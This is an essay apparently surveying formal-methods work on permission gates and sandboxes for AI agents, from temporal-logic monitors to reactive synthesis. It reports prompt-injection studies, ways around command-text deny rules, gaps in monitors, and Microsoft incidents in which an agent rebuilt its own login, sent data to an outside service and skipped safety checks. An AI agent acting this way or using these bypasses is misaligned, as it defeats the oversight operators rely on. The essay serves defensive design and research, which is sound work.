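# Generating Permission and Sandbox Rules for AI Agents from Formal Specifications

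## The software that limits an agent, and what generating it would mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools in a loop. It can read files, run commands, send messages or change a database, and companies now let agents do these things on machines that hold customer records and run live services. Ordinary software around the model controls which tools the agent may use, which files and network addresses its programs can reach, and when it must stop and ask a person. People mostly write these limits by hand, as lists of commands and folders. Some researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs, are now trying to generate the limits from a specification, a precise statement of what must and must not happen.

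### From a request to an effect

The model at the centre of an agent can only produce text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, other code performs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The request, known as a tool call, names an operation and gives its arguments. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program appends each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, this repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. The ordered record of calls and results is the trace of the session.

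A gate is code outside the model that runs after an agent requests an action but before the action happens. It can allow the action, block it, or defer it until some condition holds.

The permission rules in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are a gate that many programmers already use. Anthropic documents three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a tool run without asking, an ask rule requires a person's confirmation, and a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so nobody can make a narrow exception to a broad deny rule. An ask rule is the simplest approval gate, a rule that holds an action until a person, or a checker acting for one, approves it.

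Underneath the gate there is usually a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on the files, network and privileges available to the agent's programs. These limits also apply to whatever the agent starts, such as a package manager or a test runner, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, which describes Codex. Codex has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize the gate and sandbox as two questions, what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission.

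Products ship both layers because they fail in different cases. Suppose a company denies every command that begins with `git push`, the usual way to send code to a server. The command `git -C . push` does the same thing but doesn't match the rule, and Anthropic warns that a rule on command text is not a security boundary around a program. A sandbox without network access stops both commands because it blocks the connection, however the command is written. But a sandbox has no record of whether anyone approved the push.

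### Why the limits sit outside the model

Instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts, but in Claude Code they have no effect on what the program permits. Writing the limits into the prompt would therefore not enforce them, though it would be much easier.

A model can also follow other text instead of the developer's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, the model obeys text that it was supposed to read as data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, attributes this weakness to the input format, because the model receives a single sequence of tokens and nothing in the sequence marks which part is the developer's instructions. An attacker who can write a web page, an email or a stored note that the agent will later read can therefore include text that looks like an instruction.

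How often this works depends heavily on the set-up. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted a forged notice with a fake claim of authority in an agent's memory, next to a genuine instruction to preserve the files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. When the notice made no claim of authority, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62%, respectively. These trials used one well-aimed wording and a permissive system prompt. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 model endpoints, the average deletion rate was 1.2% under the scoring rule Leong fixed in advance, and 12.9% under a later rule that also counted deletions of a parent folder. A system prompt that expressly forbade deletion prevented most of the deletions.

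Prompts help a good deal, but they don't provide a guarantee. The prompt-level defences that Leong tested worked on some models, failed on others and stopped working when the wording changed. More training may not fix this either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

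Agents also do damage with no attacker anywhere near. Microsoft's Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal described four such failures in August 2026, after a year of running the Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services:

- When its short-lived GitHub token expired, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse.
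- Lacking a tool for images, it uploaded a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password-like credential in a code repository, quoted it in its findings, and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
- Its instructions were to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead.

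Each step was reasonable under some reading of the task. Better models will presumably take fewer such steps, but Microsoft's engineers point out that this doesn't reduce the damage when one happens, so they moved the controls out of the agent's reach.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a similar problem more than fifty years ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might write hostile programs for it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user responsible for the program may do. The list works like a table with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

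Anderson set three conditions for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise no one has grounds for believing that the first two conditions hold.

The study gives an example of a real system that failed these conditions. A Honeywell system of the time confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check was not always running. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse.

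Agent builders have adopted the idea almost unchanged. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that is the only channel between the model and its tools. It runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and it applies a short series of deterministic checks that engineers can test one by one. In Microsoft's incidents, the same conditions failed. The agent could rebuild the login because the code that governed it was on a disk the agent could read. In another case, the platform blocked an action through one tool but left it available through a different route. Anderson's requirement that the checker be completely analyzable also counts against using a second language model for that role, though such a model may be useful as an extra filter.

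For agents, timing matters as much as coverage. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the agent's host machine, starts from the observation that once an agent sends something to an outside party, the effect can't be reversed. The gate therefore has to decide before the call takes effect, because a log that reveals a leak an hour later comes too late to prevent it.

Many sensible rules depend on what has already happened, but a table of permissions doesn't record this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that can apply such rules. The monitor has an initial state and a decision function, which takes the current state, the tool and the tool's arguments, and returns a response and a new state. An update function revises the state after each step. In one example, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use, and reading untrusted material removes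 some of them.

Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list. Leong also tested an external monitor that issued signed tokens, each good for one folder. In 1,350 sandbox trials, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and all 83 attempts to delete files outside a token's folder failed. However, an intermediary with a valid token caused deletions inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. Because the checks are deterministic, Leong treats the rejections and failed attempts as a test that the code works as written. Leong also says that the monitor does not judge whether a permitted deletion is a good idea, so someone has to put that judgement into the rules.

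### A release assistant with four rules

Take a small software company that gives an agent the job of shipping updates. The assistant reads a customer export, a file of account records, to find out whom a bug affects. It can publish a new version of the software, run a check on the published version, and roll it back to the previous one. It can also ask a person for approval. The company wants four things:

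- **R1.** The assistant publishes no release before a person approves it.
- **R2.** It performs no rollback before a person approves that rollback.
- **R3.** It checks every release, and if a check fails it rolls the release back before the session ends.
- **R4.** Nothing derived from the customer export leaves the machine.

R1 and R2 concern order. The same `rollback` call is allowed after approval and forbidden before it, so a gate must record whether approval was given. An ask rule comes close to enforcing this, because it stops every matching command for confirmation. Without an ask rule, Claude Code uses its default prompt. If a user picks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command there, Claude Code saves the permission for every later session in that repository, and R1 would no longer be enforced.

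R3 is an obligation, meaning that it requires something to happen. No combination of allow, ask and deny rules can express it, because each rule governs only calls that the agent has chosen to make. The gate also needs some control over the end of the session.

R4 applies to the data itself, so a summary of the export or a single customer's name in the release notes would violate it, just as a copy of the file would. Cutting off the network would fully enforce R4 but leave the assistant unable to publish anything. A monitor that withdraws all sending tools once the assistant has read the export is also too restrictive, though less so, because the assistant could then publish only in sessions where it had not yet read the export.

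The rules also interact. R3 requires a rollback after a failed check, but R2 makes the rollback wait for a person, who may be unavailable. The specification is realizable only if some gate could satisfy both rules even then.

### Writing, verifying, monitoring and synthesizing

Four different activities are called "formal" or "policy-based" agent safety, and a guarantee from one is easy to mistake for a guarantee from another.

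Writing a policy means setting down the concrete rules that a gate or sandbox will execute. A person does this when editing a Claude Code settings file, and so does a language model when drafting one. Writing the rules provides no evidence that they together satisfy R1 to R4.

Verification starts with an existing policy or gate and tries to prove something about it. *Agenra* (2026) passes tool calls through a core written in Lean, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs, and proves properties of the core's functions. The aim is to block calls that violate the installed policy, even when the agent proposes them deliberately. This is a strong result, but the core cannot enforce R4 if the company forgot to install it. And if a compromised address directory returns the wrong recipient, the core can follow its lookup rule correctly and still send the message to that recipient.

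Monitoring checks a particular run against a formal requirement. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compiles each requirement into a small automaton that can either gate an agent's actions as they come or grade a finished trace. This works well for a rule that a refund needs prior approval, because the violation is detectable at the refund call itself. It works badly for R3, because the rollback may still come after a failed check. The automaton reports a violation only when the session ends without a rollback, and by then customers have the broken version.

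Synthesis instead starts from the requirements and a description of the tools, and a program constructs the policy. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for written office procedures, such as rules for booking travel. Language models translate the procedure into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and into constraints on the arguments of calls. An algorithm then treats the temporal rules as a game between the agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent does not control. It marks the calls that break a rule at once or make a later breach unavoidable, and the calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. The resulting gate can refuse a call that breaks no rule yet, which a monitor waiting for a definite violation cannot do. It also normally refuses the agent's request to finish while a duty is unfinished, the kind of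 hold R3 requires.

One system often combines several of these activities. Anand and colleagues, for example, synthesize a gate that then monitors the run. They treat agreement between the formal rules and a set of test traces as evidence, but not proof, that the initial translation is correct.

### The question in exact form

The description of the tools defines which calls are possible and which results each can return. A trace is a sequence *o*₀, *α*₁, *o*₁, *α*₂, *o*₂, …, where *o*₀ is the task, each *α* is a tool call and each later *o* is the environment's response. The specification *φ* defines which complete traces are acceptable, here those that satisfy R1 to R4. A gate is a function that takes the trace so far and the next proposed call, and returns allow, block or defer.

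The synthesizing program must take the tool description and *φ* and return a gate under which every complete trace satisfies *φ*, whatever calls the agent proposes and whatever the environment returns. If no such gate exists, the program must report that. A gate that blocks every call satisfies all four rules, because no release can fail if nothing is released. The gate must therefore block only what the rules require it to block, or *φ* must also require that the work gets done.

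Such a guarantee would apply to traces, and it would hold in the real world only under certain assumptions. Every action has to pass through the gate. The tool description has to include every result that can occur, such as an approval that never arrives. An entry in the trace that reads "approved" has to mean that the right person approved this release, and "derived from the customer export" has to identify the data the company is worried about. The formal version of R1 to R4 also has to match what the company meant, or a correct gate can still fall short of the safety people wanted. Can a program produce the gate from four rules like these and a list of tools, and how much of what the company cares about would the guarantee cover?

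## Rules about the order of actions, and the gates compiled from them

Somebody has to write rules R1 to R4 in a form a program can compute with before it can generate a gate from them. For rules about order, that form is usually temporal logic, which the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the dominant specification language in work on verifying agents. Ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs that never end, such as an operating system's. An agent's session ends, so most work on agents uses LTLf, the version for finite traces.

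### R1 to R3 as formulas

An LTLf formula is built from propositions, which are true or false at each position of the trace. Here, each position is one action of the release assistant together with its result. The proposition `publish` is true where the assistant publishes a release, `approve` where a person grants a request to publish, and `fail` where a check reports a fault. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) combine propositions, and temporal operators refer to later positions. The table follows the definitions in De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* for a trace with positions 0 to *last*, and adds weak until, a common abbreviation.

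| Formula | Name | True at position *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | *i* < *last*, and φ is true at *i* + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some position from *i* to *last* |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every position from *i* to *last* |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every position from *i* to *j* − 1 |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

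A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The first three rules become:

- **R1:** `¬publish W approve`
- **R2:** `¬rollback W approve_rollback`
- **R3:** `G(publish → F check) ∧ G(fail → F rollback)`

The first half of R3 covers the check after each release, and the second half covers the rollback after a failed check.

R1 needs weak until because ordinary until would also require an approval to happen. A session in which the assistant only read code would then break the rule.

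Familiar formulas can also mean something different on finite traces. On an endless run, `G F backup` means that backups keep happening. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that the last position satisfies `backup`, so the assistant could comply by making a single backup as its final action. Someone who copies a formula from an LTL textbook can therefore get a much weaker rule than the textbook describes. R3 does not have this problem, because the → between its G and F preserves the usual meaning.

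### Which release did the person approve?

The formula for R1 has a hole in it. Once a person has approved anything at all, the weak until makes no further demand, so the assistant could get version 2.4 approved and then publish 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. To require a separate approval for each release, the formula needs a variable:

`for every x: G(publish(x) → O approve(x))`

O means "once", that is, now or at some earlier position. Past-time operators like this one suit a gate because it has to allow or block the current action based on what has already happened. Enforcing this rule requires storing one bit per release. According to *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, formulas that use only past-time operators also allow an exponential improvement in computing the corresponding automaton.

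The variable makes the formula first-order, which could be a problem because the number of possible releases is unlimited. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) avoids this by letting variables range only over values that occur in the trace, such as file names or tool arguments. The program substitutes each value into the formula and checks each resulting formula separately.

Rules about matching values come up often in practice. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares video for a self-driving car. The agent estimated the camera's own motion, used the estimate to pick out moving objects, and then ran a validator on the final result. The rules required it to validate the motion estimate before using it, but it never did. The paper's policy language states this requirement with a shared variable, so a step may use *x* only if an earlier step validated the same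 *x*.

Sometimes a rule depends on a fact that isn't in the trace. In a customer-service example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent may open an order only after it has identified the user, and only if that user owns the order. The gate looks up the owner through a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies. This works only if no other process changes the record in the meantime, an assumption that Kamath and colleagues state.

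The release assistant's rule needs an equally careful definition of *x*. If *x* is a version number, the assistant can get version 2.4 approved, change the code, and publish the new code as 2.4. If *x* is a cryptographic hash of the finished build, the build from the changed code has a different *x* and needs its own approval.

### Safety properties and obligations

If the assistant publishes without approval, the trace through that call is a bad prefix, meaning that nothing the assistant does afterwards can make the trace comply. A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. R1 and R2 are safety properties. Both halves of R3 are obligations and have no bad prefixes, so a trace can violate either half only by ending before the obligation is met.

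Some rules can be violated either with or without a bad prefix. If R1 used ordinary until, publishing before approval would create a bad prefix, but a session that ended with neither publication nor approval would violate the rule without creating one. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if it has at least one bad prefix. R1 would still be enforceable by that definition, although a gate would miss violations that have no bad prefix. Xiao and colleagues use the stricter definition of safety to prove that their gate and their end-of-session grading give the same verdict.

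A deadline turns most of an obligation into a safety property. If R3 required a rollback within three actions of a failed check, three actions without a rollback after that check would form a bad prefix. A session could omit the rollback without forming a bad prefix only if it ended before the third action. VIGIL and AgentLTL both support deadlines counted in steps.

### Building the monitor for R1

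A monitor can process a formula by rewriting it after each event into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The method depends on an identity that splits weak until into a demand on the present and a demand on the future:

`¬publish W approve  =  approve ∨ (¬publish ∧ N(¬publish W approve))`

N, the weak next operator, is true if its argument holds at the next position or there is no next position. We call the whole formula *R* and consider one particular release.

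- The assistant reads a file. Both `approve` and `publish` are false, so the right-hand side becomes `false ∨ (true ∧ N R)`. The rest of the trace must satisfy *R*, and nothing has changed.
- A person approves. The right-hand side becomes `true ∨ …`, which is `true`. The rest of the trace can be anything.
- The assistant publishes. The right-hand side becomes `false ∨ (false ∧ …)`, which is `false`. No continuation will do.

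Rewriting can produce only *R*, `true` and `false`, so the monitor is an automaton with three states:

```
                  approve
  start --> WAITING ------> APPROVED
               |
               | publish
               v
            VIOLATED

  WAITING stays put on every other event.
  APPROVED and VIOLATED stay put on every event.
```

The program acts as a gate by trying each proposed call on the monitor before the call runs. If the call would move the monitor to VIOLATED, the gate blocks it and leaves the monitor's state unchanged.

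Two states are acceptable places for the session to end, WAITING and APPROVED, but they differ in what could happen next. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, separate such cases with four verdicts. A rule is *currently satisfied* if the trace would comply by ending now, and *currently violated* if it would not. The verdict becomes *permanent* when no continuation can change it. A program can compute all four from the automaton by looking at which states it can still reach. In the following session, R1 and the second half of R3 receive these verdicts:

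| Event | R1 | `G(fail → F rollback)` |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the export | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Person approves the release | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Assistant publishes | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Check fails | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| Person approves the rollback | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
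| Assistant rolls back | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

Publishing before the approval would have permanently violated R1. The verdict on R3 never becomes permanent, because a new check can always fail and a rollback can always follow.

De Giacomo and colleagues also let rules refer to the verdicts on other rules. A company could add a duty, such as telling the security team, that starts only when R1 is permanently violated. It could also specify in advance which of two rules takes priority if they conflict.

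For longer formulas, the automaton can be much larger than the formula. ContrAgent, the system built by Xiao and colleagues, therefore does the rewriting during the session and stores only the current formula, so the work per event doesn't grow with the length of the session. But it may not immediately detect that a formula has become impossible to satisfy, because a contradiction such as `F check ∧ G ¬check` isn't literally `false`. It can then report a violation later than a complete automaton would.

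### What a gate can enforce

Fred Schneider worked out the limits of this approach in 2000. As Li and colleagues summarize his result, a monitor that watches an execution and stops it at a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't enforce R3, because stopping the assistant right after a failed check also prevents the rollback, and waiting until the session ends is too late to stop anything.

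Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can do more than stop a program. They can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. Such a monitor can hold back the first step of a transaction until the remaining steps have arrived, and so enforce some rules that a halting monitor can't. Holding actions back works less well for agents, which usually need the result of one call to choose the next. It doesn't help with R3, because the assistant can't check the published version until the gate allows publication. Inserting an action is more promising. The gate could perform the missing rollback itself if it has the necessary credentials and a person has already given the approval R2 requires.

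A cheaper way to enforce part of R3 is to refuse the assistant's request to finish, as the gate of Anand and colleagues normally does. The formula treats that request as one more action:

`G(fail → (¬finish W rollback))`

This is a safety property, but customers would still have the broken version if the assistant did nothing useful until its budget ran out or if someone switched off the machine.

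Refusing an action can also do harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure halfway may leave a system in an inconsistent state. If a gate blocks the second of two linked database updates, the result may be worse than allowing or blocking both.

R4 has had no formula so far, and its strict form, called non-interference, can't be written in LTLf. Non-interference compares traces with each other, while an LTLf formula is evaluated on one trace at a time. Suppose two sessions are identical except for the contents of the customer export. If the same messages leave the machine in both, the export had no influence on them. If the release notes contain "urgent" in one session and "minor" in the other, the difference reveals something about the export, although each trace looks harmless by itself. Elkoussy and Perez say their language cannot express non-interference. A gate that monitors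 a single session can't make the comparison either.

The usual substitute is to track labels. The gate marks everything that comes from the export, passes the mark on to anything that programs or models derive from it, and enforces `G(send → ¬marked)`. This rule is a safety property of a single trace. The gate blocks some harmless messages, because marked text doesn't always reveal something about a customer.

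### ContrAgent's contracts

Many rules for agents make sense only if something outside the agent works correctly. R1, for example, relies on an approval service to report people's decisions correctly. ContrAgent writes each rule as an assume-guarantee contract, an idea from the design of physical control systems. Each contract consists of two LTLf formulas, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. Tool calls, their arguments and their number belong to the agent, while tool results, user input and permissions belong to the environment.

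During a session, each contract has one of three values. It is idle if the environment has permanently broken the assumption. It has failed if the agent has permanently broken the guarantee and the assumption might still hold. Otherwise it is active, possibly with a duty still unfinished. These values show whether the agent or its environment was at fault. The assumption needs to be chosen carefully, because formally a contract stops binding the agent once its assumption is false. ContrAgent's gate therefore refuses calls that break a guarantee and can also withhold incoming results that break an assumption. When it refuses a call, it identifies the contract involved and, where possible, what the agent must do first. A contract can also have the gate redirect the call to a safe alternative or send it to a person.

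Before any session starts, ContrAgent checks the whole library for conflicts. It uses a solver to determine whether any trace could satisfy every assumption and guarantee together. If none can, it searches for the smallest groups of formulas that contradict each other. A group counts as a conflict only if its assumptions can all hold at the same time, because contracts that never apply together can't interfere with each other.

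This check would miss the conflict between R2 and R3 that arises when nobody answers. The solver only has to find one trace that satisfies both rules, and the trace in which the person approves the rollback does.

Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on live agents with SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Each domain has a written procedure that permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks per domain.

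| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the judging model also prevented most forbidden actions, but they stopped the agent from doing a lot of permitted work too. The difference in completed work grew with the number of constraints. An agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 87% of the permitted tasks that had one or two constraints, but only 18% of those with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% in every group. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate still dropped to 68%, because a gate doesn't improve an agent's ability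 to complete tasks.

These are strong results for enforcement, but the test left out the hard task of turning informal procedures into structured constraints. SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured trees of constraints, and Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from those trees. A company would have to start from a policy document or from what its staff remember. The library also detected only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models. Correcting the most influential proposition in every run raised that figure by only 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to missing rules rather than misread events.

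The evidence on prompt injection is weaker. The AgentDojo benchmark hides attackers' instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo sessions of 22 models, rather than running agents live, and looked for the first call that ContrAgent would have blocked. The contract blocked calls with side effects if the target, such as an email recipient, came from a tool result and was not among the task's legitimate targets. Pooled over the models, attack success fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the gate wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless work.

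A replay can't show what an agent would have tried after the block. The list of legitimate targets is a bigger problem for applying the result, because it came from the benchmark's reference tasks and default environment. A real gate wouldn't have reference tasks to draw on, so 5.3% is closer to what the rule could achieve with a nearly perfect list. A second version reached 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues scored it on the same attacks it had learned its contracts from.

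Of the attacks that the first version missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it write something in its reply to the user. A gate on tool calls can't stop either kind. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values.

On GPT-4o, for which AgentDojo has published results for other defences, ContrAgent without the learned contracts cut attack success from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of the harmless tasks. A filter that asks a language model to remove unneeded tools had the same completion rate and a lower attack success rate, 6.84%. However, it added roughly 500 milliseconds to each call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent.

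Because the same contracts can grade finished sessions, Xiao and colleagues applied them to τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, which scores only the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When success also required breaking no rules, the figure was zero in every domain. Nearly all of the drop came from a single rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A formal grader treats a minor breach of form like this the same as an unapproved refund unless someone specifies which matters more. Without that rule, the figures rose to 59%, 26% and 19%.

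### Checking recorded facts, warning, and looking ahead

VIGIL, by Li and colleagues, builds its vocabulary from the session itself, whereas ContrAgent fixes its propositions beforehand. VIGIL converts each call into a record with an action, named arguments, a status and an output, so a file read looks the same whether the agent used a shell command or a special tool. A language model then translates the written instructions of a skill, an add-on package for agents, into VIGIL's policy language. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can hold together, checks each rule against the recorded facts. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call and obligations at the end of the run.

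Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled themselves, 72 with violations and 80 without. VIGIL found 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms. A language model that read the whole trace found 48 and raised 5 false alarms. AgentSpec, an earlier rule system that decides on one proposed action at a time, found 34 and raised 12 false alarms. VIGIL and AgentSpec differed little on two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation. Checking earlier actions therefore seems to help, but mainly when the rules depend on them.

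In one run, the agent started a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file, without the integrity check that the policy required between the two steps. VIGIL missed the violation because both steps happened inside the script, and it checked only the call that started the script, which looked harmless. The release assistant could break R1 in the same way by running a script that publishes. In another case, the written rule restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL wrongly flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

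AgentLTL examines how agents react when a gate refuses their calls. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models procedures to follow with simple arithmetic tools and scored compliance from 0 to 1. In one setting, the gate blocked a violating call and sent a warning. Compliance rose for five models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867, and fell slightly for the other two, which had started high. In a stricter setting, the gate ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Four models scored lowest in this setting because they couldn't recover once the run had ended. The model that had improved to 0.867 with warnings scored 0.530 here.

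The gentler setting would not be a safe gate for R1, however. If the agent's next call is an exact copy of the blocked one, AgentLTL treats it as a deliberate override and lets it through. The models rarely repeated a blocked call like this, but a prompt-injected assistant could publish without approval by making the same call twice in a row.

Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C intervenes earlier than the others, while the model is still generating the call. With open-weight models, it can discard the unacceptable part of a call and have the model generate a replacement. With models behind a commercial API, it has to ask again from the beginning. After each candidate call, Agent-C gives an SMT solver the trace so far and the entire specification, and accepts the call only if some continuation would be consistent with both.

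On the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Agent-C raised the share of sessions that followed the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. According to the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C returns only calls that comply with the specification, so the 100% mostly confirms that the program works. The gain in completed tasks is more interesting because it suggests that a refusal can steer an agent back to the right procedure. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the checking increased the average time for a harmless task from 333 to 480 seconds.

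In Agent-C's language, a rule about what must happen later can depend on a call's arguments but not on its result. This affects R3, because "after a failed check, roll back" has no direct translation. A developer could add a tool that records the failure as a separate event, as Kamath and colleagues did for a customer's confirmation.

Checking the whole specification at once catches mistakes that separate monitors miss. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant runs no checks after it logs out of the live service. The assistant publishes a release, then asks to log out before checking it. The monitor for R3 reports that a check is still due and still possible, and the monitor for the new rule reports no violation. ContrAgent evaluates each contract separately, so it would allow the logout, and the assistant could then never satisfy both rules. Agent-C's solver would find no acceptable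 continuation and reject the logout.

But the solver determines only whether an acceptable continuation exists, and it can assume any response from the environment. When the assistant proposes to publish, there is always a continuation in which the check passes, or in which it fails and a person promptly approves the rollback. Agent-C would therefore allow the release even when nobody is available to approve a rollback. A gate that could guarantee R3 would have to account for the environment's worst possible responses, which turns the problem into a game between the gate and the environment.

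## Reactive synthesis: computing a gate that wins against its environment

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a program that satisfies a specification whatever its environment does. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. Mathematicians worked on it around 1970, but practical use seemed far off, according to Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (2016). One early method extracted a program from a proof that some behaviour satisfies the specification. This works for programs without inputs, but a program with inputs may be correct only when those inputs are favourable.

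In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner, along with two other groups, argued for treating the problem as a game between the program and its environment. A correct program is a winning strategy in this game, and a specification is realizable if one exists. Realizability is stricter than satisfiability: R2 and R3 are satisfiable only because the person might approve the rollback.

### Two players and one formula

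Whoever sets up the game has to divide the propositions between the players. In the release example, the system controls `publish`, `check`, `rollback`, `ask_rollback` and `finish`. The environment controls `approve`, `approve_rollback` and `fail`. "System" here means the assistant and its gate together, since the assistant proposes actions and the gate decides which go ahead.

A strategy for the system is a function from the history so far to its next action. In *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022), the environment moves first in each round and the system sees that move before replying. An agent must act first, because a tool returns its result only after the call. The order matters because an assistant that could see the result of the check before publishing would never need a rollback.

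The strategy wins if every trace it can produce satisfies the formula. In LTLf synthesis the system also decides when the trace ends, and it must reach a compliant ending after finitely many steps. A program finds such a strategy in four steps:

1. It translates the formula into a deterministic automaton. The three-state monitor for R1 was a small example.
2. It turns the automaton into a game. In each state the system picks an action, the environment picks a result, and the automaton moves to its next state.
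3. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can force a compliant ending.
4. It reads the gate off the winning region. The gate allows an action if every possible result keeps the game inside the region.

### The release assistant as a game

Suppose a person has already approved the release, so R1 holds, and the assistant publishes at most once per session. The game then only has to record how far the release has progressed and whether the person has approved a rollback. The formula for R2 accepts a rollback approval at any time before the rollback, including before the release.

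In the table, a plus sign means the person has approved the rollback. "Settled" means the release passed its check or the assistant has rolled it back. The table leaves out moves that immediately break a rule, such as finishing the session from Failed.

| State | Moves and possible results | Joins the winning region in round |
|---|---|---|
| End | the session is over and complies | 0 |
| Settled | finish → End | 1 |
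| Ready | finish → End; publish → Published; ask → Ready+ or Ready | 1 |
| Ready+ | finish → End; publish → Published+ | 1 |
| Failed+ | roll back → Settled | 2 |
| Published+ | check → Settled or Failed+ | 3 |
| Published | check → Settled or Failed; ask → Published+ or Published | never |
| Failed | ask → Failed+ or Failed | never |

The computation runs backward from the compliant ending:

`W₀ = {End}`

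`Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ {s : some action at s has all its possible results in Wᵢ}`

Round 1 adds the three states from which the assistant can simply finish. Round 2 adds Failed+, because a rollback leads to Settled. Round 3 adds Published+, because both results of the check are now in the set. Round 4 adds nothing, so the computation stops.

The remaining states are losing. Failed is losing because the person can refuse every request, and no session that stops there satisfies R3. Published is losing because the check can lead to Failed, and asking for the rollback approval first may not help. Ready is not losing, because the assistant can choose not to publish.

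The synthesized gate therefore blocks `publish` in Ready and allows it in Ready+. R2 and R3 together require the assistant to get the rollback approved before it publishes, although nobody wrote that as a rule. The monitors from the previous section would let the release through, because the session could still end compliantly.

This gate requires a second approval for every release, even if checks fail only once a year, because the game specifies which events can happen but not how likely they are. A company that finds this too slow has to change the specification, for example by letting the assistant roll back without approval.

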